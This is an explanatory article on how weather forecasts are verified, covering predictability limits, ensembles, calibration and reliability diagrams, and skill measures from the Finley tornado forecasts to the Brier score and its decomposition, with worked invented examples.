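# How weather forecasts are judged: calibration, skill, usefulness and public trust, and what this teaches about long-range models

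## How a weather forecast is made and why it stays uncertain

A weather forecast is a statement about what the atmosphere will do at a particular place over a particular period, usually between a few hours and about two weeks ahead. National weather services and private companies issue thousands of forecasts every day, and within days anyone can compare each one with the actual weather. Meteorologists make this comparison systematically, across many forecasts, in a discipline called forecast verification. Its methods are easier to understand if you know roughly how a forecast is made and why even a very good one is uncertain.

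### From observations to a forecast

Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Satellites, weather stations, aircraft, balloons, ships and buoys supply measurements, but these contain errors and leave large gaps, so forecasting centres also use a forecast they made a few hours earlier. *From observations to forecasts* (ECMWF, 2026) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre that produces global forecasts, combines the two in a procedure called data assimilation. The result, called the "analysis", is only a best guess at the state of the atmosphere, and the next forecast starts from it.

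A computer model then carries the analysis forward. A physics-based model does this by solving the equations of the atmosphere on a three-dimensional grid, one time step at a time. *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, used a version of ECMWF's model with points about 9 km apart on 137 levels, more than 900 million points in all, and time steps of 450 seconds. A single shower cloud can be smaller than the distance between grid points, so the model must represent its effects with approximate formulas.

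Developers build an AI weather model by training a neural network on about forty years of reconstructed past weather, rather than by writing in equations of motion. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, then uses each prediction as the input for the next. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that these models run ten thousand to a hundred thousand times faster than physics-based models and now match or beat their accuracy on common measures. Hybrid models use equations for the large-scale flow and a neural network for the rest. Most AI models still start from an analysis, along with any errors it contains. ECMWF is testing a prototype that instead works directly from the last 30 hours of observations and can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest ones arriving.

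Weather services then combine model runs, correct them for known local errors, and turn the numbers into the symbols, words and percentages that the public sees.

### Why small errors grow

The classic account of forecast uncertainty comes from Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who restarted a run of a simple computer weather model by typing in values from a printout. According to the American Physical Society, the computer held .506127 in memory but the printout showed .506, and Lorenz assumed that such a small difference would not matter. The new run drifted away from the original until the two had nothing in common. *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961* (Lewis and Lakshmivarahan, 2024) places the discovery in a 12-variable model that came before the famous three-equation model people often associate with it.

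Lorenz (1963) later used the three equations in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* to describe a fluid heated from below. He found motion that obeyed fixed rules, never settled into a repeating cycle, and magnified any small change in its starting point. He also gave a simpler version that can be worked out with pencil and paper. It starts with a number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles the number if it is below one half, and otherwise doubles it and subtracts the result from 2. The rule involves no chance, yet a small error in the first number doubles at every step. An error of 0.0001 grows to about 0.4 after twelve steps, which is more than the average gap between two numbers picked at random. If the initial error is halved, it takes exactly one more step to grow that large.

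In the real atmosphere, much of the growth in forecast errors comes from advection, in which moving air carries its properties with it. Lorenz (1975) singled this out as probably the most important process. If the analysis has the wind slightly wrong, the model puts warm or moist air in slightly the wrong place, and that air then changes the winds around it.

None of this establishes how far ahead the weather can be forecast. In 1963 Lorenz wrote that the limit for the atmosphere could conceivably be "a few days or a few centuries". If errors always doubled at the same rate, as in the pencil-and-paper rule, better instruments could extend the forecast indefinitely, by the same amount each time they halved the initial error.

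Lorenz's 1969 work made a stronger claim than his earlier work: forecasts have a limit however good the observations get. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to storms thousands of kilometres across. Errors in the small motions double much faster than errors in the large ones, then spread to larger scales. Each halving of the initial error therefore adds less time than the one before, and the total stays finite. In his simplified model, motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks. The result depends on how energy is divided between large and small motions. As Zhang and colleagues note, if the small scales held little enough of it, predictability might have no limit. People use "butterfly effect" for both the earlier idea and the 1969 one, which causes some confusion,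 since only the 1969 idea implies a limit.

### Where the limit lies

The usual estimate of that limit is two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who extrapolated from an early global model in which errors doubled every five days. That was weak evidence, but later work with much better models has produced similar estimates.

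Zhang and colleagues ran ECMWF's model ten times from each of six start dates, with small differences between the starting states as large as the real uncertainty in today's analyses. They then did it again with differences one tenth that size. In the first set the runs had drifted as far apart as they ever would after 10 to 12 days; in the second it took 14 to 15. So a tenfold improvement in the analysis, which nobody expects soon, would buy three to five days. The growth of the differences fitted a simple equation:

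dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum, α is the rate at which errors in large weather systems amplify themselves, and β is the error that small-scale processes such as showers keep adding. If β were zero, each reduction in the initial error would allow a longer forecast, but when β is above zero, error builds up even from an almost perfect start. When they put an initial error of one ten-billionth into the fitted equation, the curve was almost the same as the one for the tenfold improvement.

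They put the practical limit for forecasting midlatitude weather at about 10 days and the ultimate limit at about two weeks. Both figures are for the state of large weather systems at a given moment. For features under 200 km across, the same experiments gave a limit of less than three days. Forecasts of averages, or of probabilities for broad patterns, can stay useful beyond two weeks.

Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method and experiments behind the estimate, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) answered them. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had already suggested that errors in the large scales, rather than errors cascading up from the smallest ones, may often spoil forecasts of regional weather. Circularity is also hard to avoid, because the experiments measure how fast one model run departs from another, and their results apply to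 the atmosphere only to the extent that errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere.

For a while, AI models seemed to offer a way around this. A computer can trace a neural network's output back to its input with little computation, so Vonich and Hakim could adjust the starting state in GraphCast, Google DeepMind's model, until the forecast matched what had happened. Across 732 start times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and in a smaller set of longer runs some skill remained at 33 days. The method requires the actual outcome, so forecasters couldn't use it in real time. But Vonich and Hakim argued that if some starting state leads to a good 30-day forecast, the atmosphere must be predictable that far ahead, at least in its large-scale patterns.

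The adjustments to the starting state might, however, have been making up for GraphCast's own faults. When the same adjusted states were used in Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, the gain peaked at 21%, on day four. In November 2026 the same two researchers, Vonich and Hakim, tested this directly in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting state alone and adjusted the model instead, which cut the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state. If adjusting either one works about equally well, a good fit cannot show that the starting state was at fault, and they now write that the 30-day result is uncertain as evidence for a longer limit. It seems right to set that result aside for now.

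Researchers have also asked why AI models forecast so well when they lack the butterfly effect in the strong sense described in 1969. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the missing effect to the training data, which leave out the small, fast motions where errors grow quickest. Some of its evidence comes from two versions of Pangu-Weather. The version with 24-hour steps stays useful for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps shows something much more like the butterfly effect and stays useful for 2.0 days. Some of that drop may come from errors the model adds at each step, since the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps. If the paper is right, slow error growth in an AI model is no evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere, and about two weeks remains the best estimate of the limit for forecasting day-to-day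 weather.

### From an ensemble to a chance of rain

Since nobody knows the exact starting state, forecasters run the model many times from slightly different ones. The resulting set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and its spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, says 20 to 50 runs are typical; ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 50 members. Many centres also vary the approximate formulas inside the model, because these are uncertain too. Several AI models instead start every member from the same state and use random numbers inside the network to make them differ. Chen and colleagues compared four of these models with ECMWF's ensemble for a single start date. The large-scale spread grew realistically in the AI models, but they reproduced the rapid early growth of small-scale differences poorly.

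An ensemble's raw probability of rain is the share of its members that predict rain. If 30 of 50 members have rain in Leeds tomorrow afternoon, the raw probability is 60%. There are several reasons not to publish that number as it stands. Fifty members is a small sample, so even if they were perfect random draws and the true chance were 60%, the raw probability would typically be off by about seven percentage points. The members also share one model's faults, so if the model produces drizzle too often, all 50 tend to be too wet. Finally, the spread may be too narrow, so that the members agree more than they should.

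Weather services therefore correct the raw counts statistically, using past forecasts and what followed them. If rain came on only half of the past occasions when 60% of members were wet, the published figure should move down towards 50%. Mylne (2026), in *Probability forecasts*, says ensembles are useful for decisions partly because of this processing and partly because they have more skill than single runs. The statistician Leonard Smith (2006), in *Predictability past, predictability present*, is more sceptical. He doubts that imperfect models will ever yield probabilities that we can take entirely at face value, though he thinks them well worth having. He also points out that daily percentages lose information. A 10% chance of a cold day on each of four consecutive days could mean that the same tenth of the members is cold throughout, which makes a four-day cold spell a real possibility,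 or that different members are cold each day, which makes it very unlikely.

A published "30% chance of rain" has a precise meaning, although many people interpret it differently. The US National Weather Service defines it as the probability that at least 0.01 inch (about 0.25 mm) of precipitation will fall at any given point in the forecast area during the stated period. For a forecast covering noon to six, this means a 30% chance that a rain gauge at any one spot in the area will collect at least that much. The percentage does not indicate how hard or how long it will rain. Services use different periods, and the Met Office gives percentages for a particular hour or a particular day. The chance for a whole day can never be lower than the chance for any single hour within it.

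### What counts as a good forecast

If it rains after a forecast of 30%, people may argue about whether the forecast was good. The American meteorologist Allan Murphy thought that people in such arguments often mean different things by "good", and in *What is a good forecast?* (1993) he distinguished three meanings. Consistency is the match between the published forecast and what the forecaster believes. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 30% but announces 50%, to avoid complaints if it rains, is being inconsistent whether or not it rains. Quality is the match between forecasts and the observations that follow. Value is the benefit, financial or otherwise, that people gain by using the forecast to make decisions.

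The three affect each other. The inflated 50% could mislead a farmer deciding whether to cut hay, and it would lower quality if the forecaster made a habit of it. But higher quality does not guarantee higher value. Murphy notes that the relation is nonlinear, and that a forecast can improve on a single measure of quality while becoming less useful to someone.

Judging the quality of forecasts also requires a comparison, because a forecaster in a desert can be right nearly every day by saying "dry". *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972), a publication of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, describes the usual remedy, which is to measure forecasts against a simple standard. Two standards are common in verification. Climatology always gives the long-run frequency or average for the place and date. If it has rained on 10 June in a quarter of past years, the climatological forecast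 for the next 10 June is a 25% chance of rain, whatever the sky looks like on the 9th. Persistence is the forecast that the weather will stay as it is now. It is hard to beat over the next hour but poor a week ahead, while climatology is equally good at any lead time. Forecasts reach the limit of prediction when they can no longer do better than climatology. By day 15 in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, each ensemble member looked almost like a random pick from the usual weather for that date, and a forecast built from such members adds almost nothing to the long-run records.

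## Calibration: do stated probabilities match what happens?

A forecast of a 30% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one, so one day's weather is very weak evidence about whether 30% was right. Over many days, if the forecaster's probabilities are right, rain should follow the 30% forecasts about 30% of the time, the 60% forecasts about 60% of the time, and likewise for every other figure the forecaster uses. Forecasts that pass this check are called calibrated, though meteorologists often prefer the word reliable. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of early research, gives the example of assigning a probability of 0.7 to statements that may be true or false. One false statement does not by itself discredit the 0.7, but if only 25 out of 10,000 independent statements turn out true, something is wrong with your probabilities.

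### A record of 100 days

The record below is invented and small enough to work through by hand. Every morning for 100 days, a forecaster states the chance that a particular rain gauge will collect at least 0.25 mm that day. A forecast for a whole area has to be checked at an agreed spot, which in the US programme is generally the official gauge (Winkler and Murphy, 1975, *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*). The forecaster uses only three probabilities.

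| Stated chance of rain | Days | Wet days | Dry days | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| All forecasts | 100 | 33 | 67 | 33% |

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet they include nine misses, days when the forecast had given a low probability to what happened. It rained on five days after a forecast of 10% and stayed dry on four days after a forecast of 80%. Calibration requires these misses. If all 50 of the 10% days had stayed dry, the forecaster should have said something closer to zero. Similarly, if it had rained after every forecast of 80%, the forecaster should have said 100%.

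### Reading a reliability diagram

The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram. Lichtenstein and colleagues' method is to collect many forecasts whose outcomes are known, group those with the same or similar probabilities, and calculate how often the event happened in each group. Each group then becomes one point on the diagram, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal line where the two are equal. The invented record gives three points, at 10%, 40% and 80%, all on the diagonal.

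Different faults pull the points off the line in different ways. Here are the same 100 forecasts with three other sets of outcomes.

| Stated chance | Calibrated | Overconfident | Underconfident | Biased (too wet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (50 days) | 5 wet (10%) | 10 wet (20%) | 1 wet (2%) | 2 wet (4%) |
| 40% (30 days) | 12 wet (40%) | 12 wet (40%) | 12 wet (40%) | 6 wet (20%) |
| 80% (20 days) | 16 wet (80%) | 12 wet (60%) | 19 wet (95%) | 12 wet (60%) |

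An overconfident forecaster states probabilities too close to 0 and 100%. It rains more often than stated after the low forecasts and less often than stated after the high ones, so the line through the points is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it somewhere in the middle. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, part of its guide for forecast users, describes this flattened line as a common feature of reliability diagrams, with the crossing near the climatological frequency. Underconfidence makes the line steeper than the diagonal. Bias puts the whole line on one side of the diagonal. In the last column, the average stated chance is 33% but rain fell on only 20 days, and all three points are below the diagonal. A forecaster who deliberately overstates the chance of rain, as some on television have done, would produce the same pattern.

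The "overconfident" and "biased" columns have the same value in the 80% row, so you can't tell which fault you are looking at from a single point below the diagonal without seeing the rest of the line.

You also need to know how many forecasts lie behind each point. If the chance of rain really is 80% on each of 20 days, the expected number of wet days is 16, but the actual number varies by luck, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) of √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 1.8 days. In about 95% of such records, the count would be between 13 and 19 wet days, or 65% to 95%. The corresponding range is 7 to 17 wet days (23% to 57%) for the 30 days at 40%, and 2 to 9 (4% to 18%) for the 50 days at 10%. So the 19 wet days out of 20 in the "underconfident" column would not, on its own, be evidence of underconfidence.

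The invented record is neater than a real one is likely to be, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score exactly 5, 12 and 16 in only about one record in 170. To measure the frequency behind the 80% forecasts to within five percentage points, you would need about 250 of them, which would take nearly three and a half years at 20 in every 100 days. Real records usually need to be longer still, because weather comes in spells and a forecaster who misjudges one day of a spell is likely to misjudge the next. Formal tests can help to decide whether a gap is too large to be due to chance, but they are limited by the same shortage of data.

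This is why reliability diagrams usually come with a small bar chart of how often the forecaster used each probability. It is also why grouping the forecasts involves a compromise, which *The attributes of forecast systems* (Toth, Talagrand and Zhu, 2006) discusses. Many narrow groups leave only a handful of cases behind each point, while a few broad groups can let opposite errors cancel. Suppose 15 of the 40% forecasts were for summer days and 15 for winter days, and it rained on 3 of the summer days and 9 of the winter days. The combined frequency is 12 out of 30, or 40%, which is exactly on the diagonal, although the right forecasts would have been nearer 20% in summer and 60% in winter. The paper adds that observations contain errors too, and that most verification studies ignore these errors.

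### Temperature, wind and other quantities

Rain either reaches the threshold or it doesn't, but temperature and wind speed can take many values, so a probability forecast for them is either a range with a probability attached or a whole distribution. The simplest check is coverage. If a forecaster gives a range each day that is meant to have a 50% chance of containing the day's high, about half the highs should fall inside it. If only a third do, the ranges are too narrow or in the wrong place.

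An ensemble allows a more detailed check. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, define a calibrated forecast as one where the observation can't be told apart from a random draw from the forecast distribution. The real temperature should therefore look like one more ensemble member. To test this with 50 members, forecasters sort the members' temperatures from coldest to warmest. The observed temperature can then fall into any of 51 slots: one below the coldest member, one above the warmest, and 49 in between. A rank histogram has a bar for each slot, showing how many days on record the observation fell there. If the ensemble is calibrated, each slot should get about one day in 51, so the bars should be roughly level. Even then, the observation should fall outside the ensemble's range on about 4% of days.

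The shape of an uneven histogram suggests what is wrong with the forecasts. If the members are too close together, the observation falls too often at or beyond the edges of their range, and the bars form a U. If they are too far apart, it falls too often near the middle, and the bars form a hump. If the members are generally too warm, it falls too often among the colder slots, and the bars slope down from left to right.

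A flat histogram does not prove that the individual forecasts are good. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) examines an example devised by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a head forecaster assigns each forecast to one of three students at random. One student's forecasts are always too high, another's are too low by the same amount, and the third's are centered correctly but too wide. The biased forecasts put too many observations near the ends of the histogram, the wide ones put too many near the middle, and the effects almost cancel. Over 10,000 simulated forecasts, the histogram was essentially flat, even though none of the students ever gave the right distribution.

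Meteorologists also compare an ensemble's spread with its error. They take the average of the members as a single best forecast and measure how far it was from the observed value. If the observation really behaves like an extra member, then over many days

average squared error of the ensemble mean = (1 + 1/K) × average variance of the members

where K is the number of members and the variance is the square of their standard deviation. With 50 members the factor is 1.02, so the typical error should be almost the same size as the typical spread. If the members usually differ from their average by 1°C but the average is usually wrong by 1.5°C, the ensemble is overconfident, biased or both. Equality on average is still a fairly weak result, because an ensemble with the same spread every day could achieve it. A more demanding test sorts the days by spread and looks at whether errors are larger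 on the days when the members disagreed more. If they are, the spread is a guide to how much to trust each particular forecast.

### How well calibrated real forecasts are

The idea of attaching numbers to weather forecasts goes back at least to 1906, when W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, proposed it. The US National Weather Service began giving rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965. Forecasters chose the figures using their own judgement. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied forecasts from US operational and experimental programmes and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature (*Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, 1977).

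*Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports an experiment with four experienced forecasters in Denver between August 1972 and March 1973. Two of them built their ranges by repeated halving. They first chose a temperature that the actual high or low was equally likely to be above or below, then split each side into two equally likely parts, which gave a 50% range in the middle. Splitting the two outer parts the same way gave a 75% range. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the observed temperature 45.5% of the time and the 75% ranges 73.5% of the time. Chance alone would give these percentages a standard deviation of about four points, so both results are consistent with perfect calibration. Wide and narrow ranges also seemed to contain the observed temperature about equally often, which suggests that the forecasters were using wider ranges on days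 when the temperature was harder to predict.

The other two Denver forecasters were given ranges fixed at 5°F and 9°F wide and had to state the probability that the temperature would fall inside. Their probabilities were, on average, considerably too high. Different people did the two tasks, though, and one of the fixed-width forecasters tended to guess about 1.5°F too low, which would have caused some misses with either method. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that people are better at choosing a range for a given probability than at judging the probability of a given range.

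Weather forecasters were much better calibrated than most other people researchers had tested by then. Lichtenstein and colleagues found overconfidence in most tasks. When people gave ranges that should have missed the true value only 2% of the time, the ranges missed it 20 to 50% of the time. Forecasters' years of daily practice with probabilities are an obvious explanation, but Lichtenstein and colleagues left open whether the forecasters' advantage came from experience, training, the instructions they received or the kind of quantity they were predicting.

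Raw ensemble probabilities can be much less reliable. ECMWF's guide gives a three-month example of forecasts, made six days ahead, for more than 1 mm of rain in 24 hours. When 20% of the ensemble members predicted that much rain, it fell about 20% of the time, but when 90% did, it fell only about 60% of the time. When 90% predicted more than 20 mm, it fell about 80% of the time, but such forecasts were so rare that ECMWF has very little confidence in that figure. ECMWF calls its example of European rain forecasts for four to six months ahead "not reliable at all" and advises against using them except in unusual circumstances.

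Statistical correction would bring the raw 90% in the six-day example down to about 60%. But Toth and colleagues point out that it works only if the record of past forecasts is long enough and both the model and the weather still behave as they did during that record. Because centres keep upgrading their models, they rerun the current version for past dates to build a record.

In a much larger test of recent ensembles, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with its AI ensemble, each with 50 members, on wind speed at 9,246 weather stations over 79 days in the autumn of 2025. That makes up to about 730,000 pairs of forecasts and observations for each lead time, although nearby stations often share the same errors. Both ensembles were too narrow, as their strongly U-shaped rank histograms showed, and the AI ensemble was consistently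 less well calibrated. This narrowness shrank at longer lead times as the members spread out. Statistical correction, fitted to the previous 60 days, removed much but not all of the calibration error and left the two ensembles almost equally well calibrated.

Some of that narrowness probably comes from comparing gridded forecasts with station measurements. One model has grid points about 9 km apart and the other about 30 km apart, but a station measures the wind at one spot, where a hill or a row of trees can make a difference that no ensemble member represents. The results are good evidence that raw ensembles can still be overconfident about local wind, but weaker evidence about anything else, because they cover only one season and one variable, and ECMWF upgraded both models in May 2026.

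### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster who said 33% every morning for the same 100 days would also be perfectly calibrated, because rain fell on 33 of them. The reliability diagram would have a single point, exactly on the diagonal. But these forecasts wouldn't help anyone choose a day to paint a fence, whereas the original forecasts picked out 50 days on which rain was rare and 20 on which it was common. This ability to separate occasions is called resolution. Toth and colleagues note that climatology has perfect reliability and no resolution.

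They also describe the opposite case, a system whose signals are wrong in a perfectly consistent way. If a model always predicts dry weather before rain and rain before dry weather, anyone who knows its history can reverse its forecasts and be right every time. Statistical correction can repair calibration in this way, but it can't create resolution, which requires better information about what the atmosphere will do.

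Crude methods can also be well calibrated on real data. Gneiting and colleagues tested forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, using 5,136 forecasts from 2003. One method was persistence, which uses the current speed as the forecast, with a range based on its 19 most recent errors. Its 50% ranges contained the observed speed 50.9% of the time, and its 90% ranges 89.2% of the time. In Kocsis and Baran's test, a range made from only the last 50 observations at each station had almost perfect coverage.

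Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed that forecasters should make their forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast ranges are, or how close the probabilities are to 0 or 100%. It depends only on the forecasts, so you can measure it before knowing what happened. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, they compared an ideal forecaster, who knew everything knowable about each case, with one who always gave the climatological distribution. Both looked equally well calibrated, with flat histograms and 50% ranges that contained the outcome about 51% of the time. But the climatological forecaster's ranges were about 40% wider (1.91 units against 1.35).

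The condition "subject to calibration" matters because sharpness by itself is easy to achieve. The forecaster in the 100-day record could have made the forecasts as sharp as possible by rounding 10% and 40% down to 0% and 80% up to 100%. But it would then have rained on 17 of the 80 days given a 0% chance of rain, and stayed dry on 4 of the 20 days given a 100% chance. The comparison also has to cover the same occasions, since some places and seasons are much easier to forecast than others.

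The two aims don't always conflict. The two Denver forecasters who chose their own widths gave ranges better calibrated and much narrower than those based on past temperatures. At longer lead times, Kocsis and Baran's corrected forecasts were better calibrated and sharper than the raw ones.

However, Gneiting and colleagues only conjectured that their rule holds in general. They constructed artificial cases in which a forecaster passes a standard calibration test while giving distributions that are narrower, on average, than those of someone who knows the true odds. The rule also can't rank two forecasters when one is slightly better calibrated and the other slightly sharper. Ranking them requires a single number that accounts for both qualities, such as the Brier score.

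## Skill: is the forecast better than a simple reference?

A single score can make a poor forecast look good, as American meteorologists discovered in 1884. That spring Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service, forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains were favorable for tornadoes. He counted "favorable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavorable" as a forecast of none. On that basis, 96.6% of his forecasts were right.

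Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, sets out the results as four counts:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Within two months of Finley's paper, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time. Tornadoes are so rare that the 2,680 easy, correct forecasts of "no tornado" largely determine the percentage correct.

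Yet Finley did know something about tornadoes. A tornado occurred after 28% of his tornado forecasts and after only 0.9% of his other forecasts, a ratio of about 33 to 1. Gilbert, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle all proposed measures that reflect this difference. Meteorologists still use them, mostly under names that later authors gave them. In the table below, a hit is a tornado that Finley forecast.

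| Measure and modern name | How to calculate it | Finley | Always "no tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction correct | Correct forecasts ÷ all forecasts | 0.966 | 0.982 |
| Gilbert's first measure (threat score) | Hits ÷ occasions with a tornado forecast, observed or both: 28/123 | 0.228 | 0 |
| Gilbert's second measure (equitable threat score) | The same, after subtracting the hits expected by chance from both numbers | 0.216 | 0 |
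| Peirce's measure (true skill statistic) | Share of tornadoes forecast − share of tornado-free occasions with a false alarm: 28/51 − 72/2,752 | 0.523 | 0 |
| Doolittle's 1888 measure (Heidke skill score) | Correct forecasts beyond those expected by chance, as a share of the most possible | 0.355 | 0 |

All four alternatives put Finley ahead of someone who never forecasts a tornado, but each has weaknesses. Gilbert criticized his first measure for tending to be higher for common events than for rare ones, partly because chance produces more hits when an event is common. His second measure corrects for the hits expected by chance. Finley would have had about 1.8 of these (100 × 51/2,803), so the correction is small here. Both of Gilbert's measures treat a false alarm and an unforecast tornado as equally bad, though people in the tornado's path might consider the unforecast tornado worse.

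Peirce's measure has a different problem with rare events. Tornado-free occasions are so common that even many false alarms make up only a small share of them. If Finley had issued 300 more tornado forecasts, with 10 hits and 290 false alarms, Peirce's measure would have risen from 0.523 to 0.614, while Gilbert's first measure would have fallen from 0.228 to 0.092.

Doolittle wrote that he did not claim his 1888 measure had "any scientific value". He thought it was a mistake to average success over two such different kinds of forecast. Paul Heidke reinvented the measure in 1926, and the US Climate Prediction Center uses it for its seasonal outlooks, according to the centre's *Skill Score Explanation*. Doolittle's 1885 measure gives Finley 0.142, but it also gives a perfect score to a forecaster who is wrong every time. The climatologist Wladimir Köppen concluded in 1893 that no single number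 could express the worth of a forecast. He recommended that weather services use full tables of forecasts and outcomes for their own assessments, and give the public a direct statement with concrete examples.

### The Brier score

Finley's forecasts were either yes or no. For forecasts that state a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it while working at the US Weather Bureau. In its modern form for a yes-or-no event, it is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

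Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's original version also added the squared error for "no rain", so its values are twice as large.

For the invented 100-day rain record, the squared errors add up as follows:

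| Stated chance | Wet days | Dry days | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 × 0.81 = 4.05 | 45 × 0.01 = 0.45 | 4.50 |
| 40% | 12 × 0.36 = 4.32 | 18 × 0.16 = 2.88 | 7.20 |
| 80% | 16 × 0.04 = 0.64 | 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 | 3.20 |
| All | | | 14.90 |

Dividing by 100 days gives a Brier score of 0.149. You can't tell whether that is good without knowing how hard the weather was to forecast. Northern Vermont University's teaching page *The "Climatology" Technique* uses the hypothetical example of Los Angeles getting rain on one summer day in 100. Someone who forecast a 1% chance of rain every morning would have a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks far better than 0.149 but takes no forecasting ability.

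The score therefore needs a reference. A climatological forecast of 33% every day would have scored 0.33 × 0.67² + 0.67 × 0.33², or 0.221, on the 100-day record. The Brier skill score is then

skill = 1 − (forecast's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score) = 1 − 0.149/0.221 = 0.33

A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative score means worse. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* describes a skill score as the proportion of the total possible gain in accuracy that a forecast achieves. The forecaster in the record therefore achieved about a third of the possible improvement on climatology, which doesn't mean the forecaster was right a third of the time.

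Some of that gain could be luck. If the stated probabilities are right and the days are independent, the difference between the two Brier scores, 0.072, has a standard deviation of about 0.020. A hundred days are therefore enough to be fairly confident that these forecasts beat climatology, but not to measure the gain precisely.

### Splitting the score into three parts

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score can be split into three terms:

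Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The reliability and resolution terms are calculated by grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency, weighted by the number of days in the group. Despite its name, it is a penalty, so zero is best. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, weighted the same way. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself, so it depends only on the weather.

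In the 100-day record, every group's frequency matches its stated probability, so reliability is 0. Resolution is

[50 × (0.10 − 0.33)² + 30 × (0.40 − 0.33)² + 20 × (0.80 − 0.33)²] ÷ 100 = 0.072

and uncertainty is 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.221. The Brier score is therefore 0 − 0.072 + 0.221 = 0.149, as before. Most of the resolution comes from the 20 days at 80%. The 30 days at 40% contribute almost nothing, because 40% is so close to what climatology would have said.

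The split shows what goes wrong when a forecaster exaggerates. Suppose the forecaster in the record changes 10% to 0% and 80% to 100% but keeps the 40% forecasts. The forecasts are now sharper, but the five wet days at 0% and the four dry days at 100% each add a full point to the sum of squared errors. The Brier score worsens to (5 + 7.2 + 4)/100 = 0.162. The table compares this score with those of other sets of forecasts, including the overconfident set from the discussion of calibration, which had different outcomes.

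| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 0 | 0.072 | 0.221 | 0.149 | 0.33 |
| 33% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.221 | 0.221 | 0 |
| 10% becomes 0%, 80% becomes 100% | 0.013 | 0.072 | 0.221 | 0.162 | 0.27 |
| 10% and 40% become 0%, 80% becomes 100% | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.05 |
| Overconfident example | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.224 | 0.213 | 0.05 |

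The forecasts in the last two rows have almost the same skill but need different repairs. Statistical correction would remove the reliability penalty from both, improving the fully rounded forecasts from 0.210 to 0.166 but the overconfident ones only from 0.213 to 0.200. The main fault of the overconfident forecasts is low resolution, which correction can't fix.

*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) extends the split to almost every kind of forecast. Pohle interprets resolution as the information in the forecasts and the reliability term as the penalty for systematic mistakes. This also helps clarify the rule that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, which Gneiting and colleagues had conjectured. Pohle notes that Alexander Tsyplakov proved it in 2011 for a strict definition of calibration, under which the forecast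 matches the distribution of outcomes that follow it. But real forecasts are rarely calibrated that perfectly, and a forecaster may have to accept slightly worse calibration to gain resolution. The Brier score puts both on the same scale, so it can show whether the gain in resolution outweighs the loss in calibration.

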